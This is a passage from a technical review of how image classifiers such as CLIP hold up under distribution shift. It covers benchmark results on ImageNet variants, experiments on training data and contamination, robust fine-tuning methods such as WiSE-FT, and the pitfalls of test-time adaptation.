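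Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures helped much more. It lowered a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. (The paper's text gives this as a 37.5% improvement, but the difference is 33.3 points.) Renditions among the Instagram pictures may explain part of this gain, but they cannot easily explain the gain on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs. The same network's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 10.2% to 45.4%, and Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, reported 61.0% for the largest Instagram-pretrained network. That network was still about 25 points less accurate on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

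### CLIP's zero-shot scores

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP improved robustness on several natural shifts at once, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where earlier training methods had achieved little. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 at 12 points for ImageNet-trained models and 6 points for CLIP.

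The table compares two networks fine-tuned or trained on ImageNet labels with three small CLIP models, all of the same design (ViT-B/32). The CLIP scores come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). LAION is a public collection of captioned web pictures. All figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Scores published | Protocol | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
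|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2019–2020 | trained on ImageNet-1K labels | 78.3 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 6.1 | – | 29 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 2020 | pretrained, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 82.2 | – | 75.8 | 45.4 | – | – |
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 2023 | zero-shot | 63.4 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 31.4 | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 2023 | zero-shot | 62.9 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
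| CLIP, half of LAION plus ImageNet-1K | 2023 | written class names, after training on ImageNet pictures | 68.7 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 50.2 | 44.0 |

OpenAI's model is 15 points less accurate than the ResNet-152 on ImageNet but 28 points more accurate on renditions. The line that Recht's team fitted to ordinary models predicts 50.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy as OpenAI's. OpenAI's model scores about 5.8 points above that, which is its effective robustness. Some of this lead may come from using ImageNet as the baseline for a model trained on web data.

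The OpenAI and LAION models trained on 400 million pictures have nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but OpenAI's is 10 points better on ImageNet-A and LAION's is 7 points better on sketches. The two training sets are about the same size, so these differences more likely come from what the sets contain or from details of training.

The last row shows the effect of adding a small amount of standard data. The model trained on half of LAION alone scored 62.1% on ImageNet and 72.6% on ImageNet-R. Adding the million or so pictures in ImageNet's training set raised the ImageNet score by 6.5 points and the ImageNet-R score by 0.3 points.

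### Captions, prompts or pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways that might explain its robustness. It trained on captions instead of class labels, used written prompts at test time, and had a *contrastive* loss, which compares matching image-caption pairs with mismatched ones. It also used far more pictures, from different sources. Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately.

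To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses, so the researchers could recover the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written. Their dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has this text for 463,622 of the ImageNet-1K training pictures. The text includes the name of the correct class for 94% of them.

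The team trained one set of ResNet-50 networks on these pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line on most natural shifts, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the language network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The low accuracy of these networks limits the result. The best caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R. When the team replaced the captions with "A photo of a" followed by the class name, ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the 48.7% from ordinary training on labels. Real captions evidently contain much text that does not help with this task.

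Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse experiment, keeping the pictures that make CLIP robust and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures:

1. Pretrain a vision transformer on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture.
2. Search each caption for the names of ImageNet classes.
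3. Keep the pictures whose captions name exactly one class, and use that class as the label. This leaves 1.7 million pictures.
4. Discard the captions and fine-tune the network on the labels.

The finished network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average over the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. The network never processed a sentence, but its labels came from captions, so language had a small part in the result.

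The prompts made no difference to robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments, the team varied the templates and class names and surrounded the names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model worse. A model that answers at random part of the time shows the same effect. An ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 68.7% on the shifted one lies exactly on the invented line used earlier to illustrate effective robustness. If it guesses on half of the images, its scores fall to about 40% and 34.4%. The line gives 26.8% for a standard accuracy of 40%, so the guessing model has an effective robustness of +7.6 points.

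Several networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly because developers can gather varied captioned pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them.

The evidence against captions and prompts as causes is strong for models of this size, but the evidence against quantity is weaker because it comes from random subsets of a single collection. Larger collections of web images usually include more kinds of picture, so developers cannot easily increase quantity and variety separately.

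### The observational case for image-text training

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, a workshop paper from the same year (2022), examined published models and reached a different conclusion. The paper counts a classifier as robust if it reaches at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted tests. Only three models met this standard on natural shifts, and all three had trained on images paired with text. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

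| Model | Training pictures | Image-text training | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept | Implied average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 6.6 billion | yes | 85.7% | 97.3% | 83.4% |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion | yes | 76.4% | 98.2% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | yes | 75.5% | 93.8% | 70.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million | no | 88.3% | 80.7% | 71.3% |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 1 billion | no | 86.4% | 79.5% | 68.6% |
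| SEER (self-supervised) | 1 billion | no | 85.8% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 300 million | no | 85.2% | 66.2% | 56.3% |

Measuring robustness by the share of ImageNet accuracy a model keeps on the shifted sets favours models with low ImageNet accuracy. CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 have practically the same average accuracy on those sets, but only CLIP counts as robust by this measure, because EfficientNet-L2 has higher ImageNet accuracy.

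The share also compares accuracies measured on different sets of classes. For OpenAI's small CLIP model, the five shifted scores in the previous section's table average 48.6%, which is 76.7% of its ImageNet accuracy. The meta-analysis also reports 76.7%, so it divides ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A scores on 200 easy classes by accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This makes the drop look smaller than it is, so a share of 98% does not mean that a model has almost stopped losing accuracy under these shifts.

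BASIC and ALIGN still have the two highest averages. But they also trained on more images than any other model in the table, and from different sources, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of text from the effect of data. Fang's experiments separate these effects, but only for smaller and weaker models.

### Fewer pictures from more sources

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with more accurate models. They made the task easier by keeping only 100 ImageNet classes, and built a training collection called JANuS from ImageNet, Open Images, LAION and YFCC. Every picture has both a label and a caption. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on the labels. The shifted score is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

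| Training data | Pictures | 100 ImageNet classes | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| the same, plus Open Images | 240,000 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| the same 100 classes, plus LAION | 480,000 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS, all four sources | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS plus more of YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
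| ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

The network trained on 1.2 million images from four sources was almost 12 percentage points more accurate on the shifted test sets than the one trained on 12 million ImageNet images, but 3 points less accurate on the standard ImageNet test set.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of variety. All JANuS pictures belong to the 100 test classes, whereas only about a tenth of ImageNet-1K's do, so JANuS also has far more examples of each class. Taori's experiments suggest that having more examples per class would not by itself raise effective robustness, but Feuer's table does not control for this difference.

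Feuer and colleagues report that their network, trained on 2.4 million pictures, was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. The claim applies only to their 100-class task. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A share just 35 classes with those 100, and CLIP was not trained for any particular list of classes. The team also reported each network's best average over the checkpoints tested during training, and choosing a checkpoint by its score on the shifted sets somewhat inflates that score. Even so, someone who needs 100 known classes can apparently get much of CLIP's robustness by training on a small set of pictures from several sources.

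When trained on the same pictures, Feuer's image-text models were never more robust than models trained on labels, and at the larger sizes they were less robust. This agrees with Fang's result, at a much higher accuracy. Among more than 650 published models, image-text training had an advantage on the 100 varied classes, but not reliably on all 1,000 classes or on dog breeds when the collection had fewer than 400 million pictures. Ambiguous class names may be part of the reason. OpenAI's list for ImageNet has two classes called "missile" and two called "sunglasses", and prompts can't distinguish between classes with the same name.

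Feuer's team disputes that training data explains nearly all differences in robustness. Two networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, VGG-16 and the newer VOLO-D5, averaged 26.6% and 59.4% accuracy on the four shifted sets. But VOLO-D5 is also 14 points more accurate on ImageNet, and ImageNet-A exaggerates such differences, so the effect of architecture on robustness is smaller than the 33-point gap.

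Mixing a good data source with a worse one can make a model less robust than training on the good one alone. According to Mayilvahanan's team, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on two sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. For example, if one source gives +8 points on sketches and another gives +2, the mixture would give between +2 and +8. Developers should therefore train a small model on each source and compare the results before combining the sources.

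### Looking for the test set in the training data

Web collections are so broad that they may contain the test images or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this for LAION-400M. They used the image network of a CLIP model to turn each image into a vector, and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They then found each test image's nearest neighbour, the most similar training image.

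About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set. Of the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, 0.14% had a near duplicate in LAION-400M and 2.67% had one in the ImageNet training set.

Copies of test images in the training data are too rare to explain CLIP's scores, but similar images might explain them. A LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar training image (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation doesn't prove that similar training images raise accuracy, because sketches unlike anything on the web may also be unusually hard to classify.

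To measure the effect directly, the team removed pictures and trained again. They first discarded duplicates and very similar pictures within LAION, which halved it to about 200 million, then added ImageNet's training pictures. Next, for each test image $t$, they removed every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar to it than anything in ImageNet:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

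Suppose a test sketch of a cat has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest ImageNet training image. A LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.72 to the sketch is removed, and one with a similarity of 0.55 stays. After this step, no test image has a closer neighbour in LAION than in ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 models trained from scratch on each collection.

| Pictures removed from LAION | Number | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
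|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 68.66% | 59.70% | 72.90% | 23.33% | 50.21% | 43.99% |
| close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 59.52% | 69.35% | 22.70% | 44.78% | 44.12% |
| close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 59.60% | 69.48% | 23.44% | 46.92% | 45.08% |
| close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 58.61% | 67.88% | 22.15% | 44.12% | 44.39% |

Removing the close neighbours of the sketches cost 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch. This was 4% of the collection. Halving LAION beforehand had cost less than one point, so the loss comes from which pictures went, not how many. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet the removals made little difference. (The paper says that removing the neighbours of all six sets lowered every score, but the one on ObjectNet rose slightly.)

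An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would classify roughly 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's lead over such a model was about 36 points before the removal and 31 after it. Close neighbours account for about 15% of the lead, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that they are not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

The method matches only the nearest neighbour, so if ImageNet contains one close drawing of a triceratops, thousands of equally close drawings can remain in LAION. The method also relies on similarity scores from a CLIP model, which may rate two pictures as alike based on features that a person would not use to compare them.

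The same team used similarity to choose pictures as well as to remove them. Training on the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to the six test sets gave about the same accuracy as training on 200 million. This can save computing time, but the six sets are then less suitable for testing the resulting model, because the team used them to select its training data.

### Removing a whole kind of picture

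The removal left most of the drawings in LAION in place. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. The results therefore don't show how CLIP would perform if it had never trained on a sketch. To find out, a tester would have to remove every rendition and retrain the model.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues explained in 2023 why they had not attempted this. It needs a classifier that sorts training pictures by style almost without error, and someone has to decide what counts as a rendition. A photograph of a tattooed arm, or of a mug with a small drawing on it, is both a photograph and a rendition. The problem is worse for ImageNet-A, because nobody can say what kind of picture it contains.

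Small error rates matter at this scale. If 5% of 200 million pictures are renditions and the sorting program finds 99% of them, 100,000 remain, more than three times as many as ImageNet-R contains. A careful procedure would therefore remove doubtful pictures along with the clear renditions, and have people check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many renditions were missed. It would also train a second model after deleting the same number of pictures at random, so that the difference between the two models is the effect of the missing style.

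A more targeted experiment would remove the sketches of only some classes from the training data. If the model still recognised sketches of dogs after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, it would have combined a familiar object with a familiar style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP can do this.

These experiments are expensive, since each of the team's models took several days to train on eight data-centre GPUs. They also require access to the training data, and OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP. For a closed model, the practical alternative is to test on pictures that did not exist when its developers collected their data, such as newly commissioned drawings.

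### A remedy, or a test that no longer works

These results support two readings. The first is that wide coverage in the training data is the remedy, and that a user who gets correct labels need not care why the model succeeds. Fang's and Feuer's experiments show that developers can get this coverage by adding sources that differ from the ones they have.

On the second reading, the test no longer measures generalisation. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that, without examining the Instagram pictures, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift at all for the network trained on them. A high score then shows that the developers' training data covered this kind of picture. It is weaker evidence of how the network would perform on kinds that neither the developers nor the test's makers thought of.

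Removing close neighbours weakens the second interpretation but doesn't refute it. CLIP does not depend mainly on near copies of the test images, and the removal had almost no effect on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. But the training set still contained millions of web pictures in many styles, so for renditions, the ImageNet model at 14% is still being compared with a model that had far more drawings in its training data.

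One of Feuer's experiments offers a little evidence of broader generalisation. The team removed from YFCC every picture whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet class, and trained an image-text model on the remaining 10 million. The model correctly labelled 32.9% of pictures from the 100 varied classes, compared with 74.1% for a model trained on the full 15 million and 1% for guessing. On 100 dog breeds it scored only 3.4%. Some pictures of the classes probably stayed in the training set under other words, such as a terrier captioned "our dog", and these may have helped the model.

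Training data also has gaps that these test sets cannot reveal, such as uneven coverage of household photographs from different regions. Claiming that a model will cope with unforeseen conditions requires showing that the test images were unlike its training data.

### How much room the test sets have left

Scores near the top of a test set are a poor guide to which model is better. ImageNet scores were close to that point by 2022. EfficientNet-L2 scored 88.3%, and Geirhos's team cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong, which leaves perhaps 6 points for real improvement.

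BASIC's implied average of 83.4% on the shifted sets leaves at most 17 points for improvement, and faulty labels put some of those out of reach. ImageNet-A's creators expected careful people to score only about 90% on it. ImageNet-R probably has less room for improvement than Sketch or ObjectNet. An Instagram-trained network had reached 75.8% on ImageNet-R by 2020, and even small CLIP models score around 70% on it, but only 42% to 50% on Sketch and 44% on ObjectNet. These scores date from 2023 or earlier, so current models probably have less room left to improve.

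New scores can be compared with these only if they were measured under the same protocol. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises the ImageNet score and can lower the others, while a zero-shot score depends on the prompts and on how many classes the model can choose from. Multimodal chat models answer in free text, so the tester can either list the classes in the question or match the answer to a class afterwards, and the two methods can give different scores for the same model.

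To find out whether a test set is still useful for a particular model, a tester can draw a random sample of the model's errors, perhaps 200, and have people check the labels without seeing the model's answers. If 120 of the 200 have faulty or undecidable labels, a model with a 10% error rate has only about 4 percentage points left to gain.

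## Adapting a pretrained model without losing robustness

Few pretrained networks exactly fit a task such as sorting images into a museum's categories or a clinic's grades of disease, so developers usually fine-tune a network on labelled examples from the task. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on pictures like those examples, but it can undo much of the robustness that a network such as CLIP gained from varied pretraining data.

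### The cost of fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured this loss on a large CLIP model. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet twice, once adjusting only the last layer and once adjusting every layer. The last row of the table gives the results of their remedy, which averages two sets of weights. All figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

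| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

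Fine-tuning every layer raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A and rose by 6.3 on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 would not have seen the losses.

ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to which training settings preserve robustness. When the team fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates, the resulting models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under distribution shift.

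### How a new last layer can distort the features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for why fine-tuning can reduce robustness in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A new task usually needs a new last layer, which starts with random weights. While training corrects that layer, it also changes the layers below, mainly in ways that affect pictures like the training examples.

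They proved this for a simplified network that predicts a number, $v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns a picture $x$ into features, and $v$ is the last layer. For a training picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = -2\,(y - v^\top B x)\, v\, x^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training image $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$ and training never changes the features $Bu$. Training does change the features of the training images, but the same last layer is applied to both.

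Suppose pictures have two coordinates, the pretrained features are $B = (1, 1)$, and the correct last layer is $v = 2$. The only training picture is (1, 0), with the answer 2. *Linear probing*, which trains the last layer and freezes the rest, finds $v = 2$, so it also gives the correct answer, 2, for the unfamiliar picture (0, 1). Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ in very small steps ends at $v = 1.25$ and $B = (1.60, 1)$, which gives the correct answer for the training picture but 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1).

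Kumar and colleagues' remedy, LP-FT, begins with linear probing and then fine-tunes every layer. In the example, the second stage changes nothing because the error is already zero. They tested the three methods on ten real shifts:

| Method | ID accuracy, six datasets | OOD accuracy, ten test sets | The four ImageNet variants among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 48.1% |
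| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 58.1% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 60.6% |

Linear probing did worse than fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small. It also did worse under a larger shift when the pretrained network was weaker (66% against 71%). Freezing the pretrained features, as linear probing does, helps only if they are good and the new images are quite different from the training images.

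The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. On animal photographs, LP-FT moved the features about one-seventeenth as far as fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts. But fine-tuning moved the features of ID pictures only 13% further than those of OOD pictures, a much smaller difference than in the simplified network. On satellite images, it moved the OOD features further than the ID features. A random last layer cannot be the only cause, because Wortsman's team started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and still lost 4.8 points.

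### Averaging the weights

The remedy in Wortsman's table, WiSE-FT, needs no extra training. The developer fine-tunes the network as usual, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + a\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, setting $a = 0.5$ gives 0.4. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original.

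With $a = 0.5$, the averaged network beat the fine-tuned one by 14.5 points on ImageNet-A, 9.6 on ImageNet-R, 7.8 on ObjectNet, 6.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.7 on ImageNetV2. It was also slightly better on ImageNet itself. Wortsman and colleagues also report gains under shift of 3.5 points on the FMoW satellite images and 6.2 on iWildCam, with in-distribution performance falling by at most 0.3 points.

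It is surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a classifier no better than chance. A pretrained network and its fine-tuned version share a starting point, and accuracy usually stays high along the straight line between their weights. Why this happens is still an open question. The two networks also make different mistakes. When the team fine-tuned only the last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted sets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the better model's predictions.

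Some kinds of fine-tuning may move the weights too far for averaging to work. With the training method introduced in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), a middle value of $a$ did not give the usual benefit, possibly for this reason. Averaging also has little to preserve if the original model cannot do the task. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), zero-shot CLIP scored about 50% on the Camelyon tissue patches, which is chance level.

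Wortsman and colleagues recommend $a = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the coming shift. They also report results for an "optimal" $a$, which they chose separately for each column of results using the test scores. It raised the average on the shifted sets only from 76.9% to 77.4%, so a developer loses little by fixing 0.5 in advance. If ID accuracy matters more, the developer can instead choose an acceptable drop in ID accuracy, such as 0.2 points, and use the smallest $a$ that stays within it on ID validation data. This rule needs no shifted pictures, but it makes sense only if the zero-shot model is good at the task.

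### Whether more pretraining data protects a model

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested this with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, -R, -Sketch and -C. The tester fine-tunes a network on one of them, measures how its accuracy changes on the other seven, and repeats this for each of the eight. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ before fine-tuning and $A_i^{(j)}$ the accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the score is

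$$\text{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

Before fine-tuning on the small shifted sets, a vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION pictures (LAION-2B) scored 68.8% on ImageNet-R, and one pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 56.8%. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model had lost more accuracy than models pretrained on smaller collections and was now less accurate than they were under shift. A model pretrained on 400 million LAION pictures had the same problem, but one pretrained on 100 million did not, nor did models pretrained on class labels.

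Hwang's team used one learning rate for every network in the main comparison and varied it in an appendix. Wortsman's results show how much the learning rate can matter. A developer whose large model collapses should still try a lower rate before switching to a smaller model. Linear probing worked best among the methods Hwang's team tried on LAION-2B models.

The ranking differed for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K. Two methods in the table limit forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, and LwF trains the network to keep producing its earlier outputs.

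| Method | Average change over all eight runs, in points | Change after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| LwF | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| Average of the pretrained, fine-tuned, EWC and LwF weights | +3.9 | +0.7 |

The averages are probably too favourable. Three of the eight sets consist of computer-altered ImageNet test pictures, so a network fine-tuned on one of them has already trained on versions of the photographs in the other two. This could inflate the gains, but it would not explain the LAION models' losses.

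### Adapting to unlabelled test pictures

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model while it is in use, without labels. MEMO, which barely helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, is one such method. Most recent methods start from CLIP. A common one, TPT, adjusts the prompt for each picture:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the picture and classify all 64 versions.
2. Keep the 10% of versions with the most confident predictions.
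3. Average their predicted probabilities to get $\bar p$, and calculate the entropy $H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$. It is low when one class has nearly all the probability.
4. Adjust the numbers that represent the prompt to lower the entropy, usually in one step.
5. Classify the picture with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods in one codebase. The table gives the accuracy of some of them with a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16).

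| Method | What it changes | V2 | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 60.9% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| TPT | the prompt | 63.1% | 52.1% | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| TPS | the vector that represents each class | 64.0% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% |
| DoTA | running statistics for each class | 63.7% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 50.3% |
| OnZeta | running estimates, including class frequencies | 63.3% | 48.6% | 75.5% | 52.1% |
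| ZERO | nothing; confident versions of the picture vote | 63.3% | 56.1% | 76.7% | 47.7% |

TPS has an advantage unrelated to adaptation, because it uses class descriptions written with GPT-4 while the zero-shot baseline uses only "a photo of a" followed by the class name. A fairer baseline would give zero-shot CLIP the same descriptions.

To find the source of the gains, the team varied one part of TPT and TPS at a time, mainly on ImageNet-A:

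| Change | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| More altered copies, with one update | +3.8 points | +7.5 points |
| Keeping only the most confident 10% of versions | +3.0 points | +7.7 points |
| 20 updates instead of one | +4.1 points | +0.7 points |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the number and quality of the altered copies, not from more optimisation. This is clearly true of TPS. For TPT, the extra updates helped about as much as the extra copies but took 15 times as long as a single update. ZERO supports the conclusion, since it changes no weights and still matched the accuracy TPT reached after 20 updates.

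Some of the benefit on ImageNet-A may come from better framing. Replacing AugMix, the default way of altering the copies, with plain random crops and flips raised TPS's accuracy there from 58.5% to 62.0%, but made no difference on ImageNet-R. This fits the earlier finding that many ImageNet-A objects become recognisable in a suitable crop.

### When test-time adaptation fails

Low-entropy predictions are confident but can still be wrong. Tent adapts a model by adjusting its normalisation layers to lower entropy. When Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) applied it to CLIP on artificially corrupted pictures in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95. Each update reinforces such errors, and the predictions can collapse onto a few classes.

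The danger grows when updates accumulate. Huang's team ran TPT on ImageNet-A without resetting the prompt after each picture. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first 500 pictures, 17.4% on the third 500 and about 3% by the end. The model stayed stable when the team used the correct labels to select only altered copies that it classified correctly. It also stayed stable when they replaced a fifth of those copies with misclassified ones, but collapsed when they replaced half.

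To prevent collapse, Kim and colleagues add a term that rewards variety across a batch of $B$ pictures. Leaving out a filter for unreliable pictures, their loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) - H(\bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is now the average prediction over the batch. They also combine CLIP with DINO v2, a network trained on images without text. The method beat the best comparable one by 3.5 to 4.8 points on three sets of corrupted pictures, but these are synthetic shifts.

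The formula also shows why small batches and skewed classes cause trouble. With a single picture, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing. With several, the loss is lowest when the predictions are confident and spread over as many classes as possible. If a camera trap sends a burst of 16 frames of the same impala, the term that rewards this spread penalises the model for labelling them all correctly. Small batches also make estimates of a feature's average noisier, which affects methods that rely on them. An average over 4 independent pictures has four times the standard error of an average over 64.

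In Huang's tests with skewed streams, most methods stayed close to zero-shot CLIP but did worse as the skew increased. MOON, which is designed to exploit the class mix, reached 71.0% when each class arrived in one block. It would need retesting on a stream with an ordinary mix.

Changes during the stream are another risk, because what a model has stored from daytime pictures may cause errors at night. Even the order of the same pictures matters somewhat. On food photographs, one method that stores earlier features scored 87.3% when easy pictures came first and 85.7% when hard ones did. Resetting the model after every picture prevents errors from accumulating but also discards any useful information it has stored.

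### Dividing the data for tuning and testing

All these methods have settings, and choosing them by their score on the OOD test set inflates that score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a tester scores each on 1,000 pictures. If the sampling errors were independent, the highest-scoring setting would reach about 72.7% by luck. Settings tested on the same pictures have correlated errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

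Choosing settings on OOD data can also change which method wins. Kumar and colleagues normally chose the learning rate and stopping point on ID validation data, and linear probing then beat fine-tuning on satellite images from other continents by 36.6% to 32.0%. When they chose the settings for both methods on the OOD data, fine-tuning won by 40.2% to 37.1%. Only the ID-tuned result estimates the accuracy a developer would get without labelled images from those continents.

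Test-time methods need the same care, even though they use no labels while running. On ImageNet-A, TPT's accuracy ranged from 47.4% to 52.7% depending on the learning rate, and the lowest figure is below that of zero-shot CLIP. For A-TPT, another test-time method, Huang's comparison follows the original paper and uses a setting eight times as large for fine-grained datasets as for natural shifts. A user with a stream of unlabelled pictures may not know which setting applies.

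A sound division keeps a separate shifted set for development. The last column shows how it could work for a wildlife classifier.

| Data | Purpose | Wildlife example |
|---|---|---|
| ID training set | fit the weights | pictures from existing cameras |
| ID validation set | choose the learning rate and stopping point | the same cameras on other days |
| Development shift | choose the method, $a$ and any test-time settings | one group of new cameras |
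| ID test set | measure final ID accuracy | existing cameras on further days |
| OOD test set | measure final accuracy under shift, once | a different group of new cameras |

A developer who claims robustness to unforeseen shifts should use different kinds of shift for development and testing, such as blurred pictures for development and drawings for the final test. If no labelled shifted pictures are available for development, the developer should fix $a$ at 0.5 and not use the OOD test set until the final test.

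For test-time adaptation, the tester should present the development pictures in the order, batch size and class mix expected in use. The tester should then run the adapted and unadapted models on the same final stream and report the accuracy of each for every block of pictures, because an average over the whole stream can hide a collapse in accuracy near the end.
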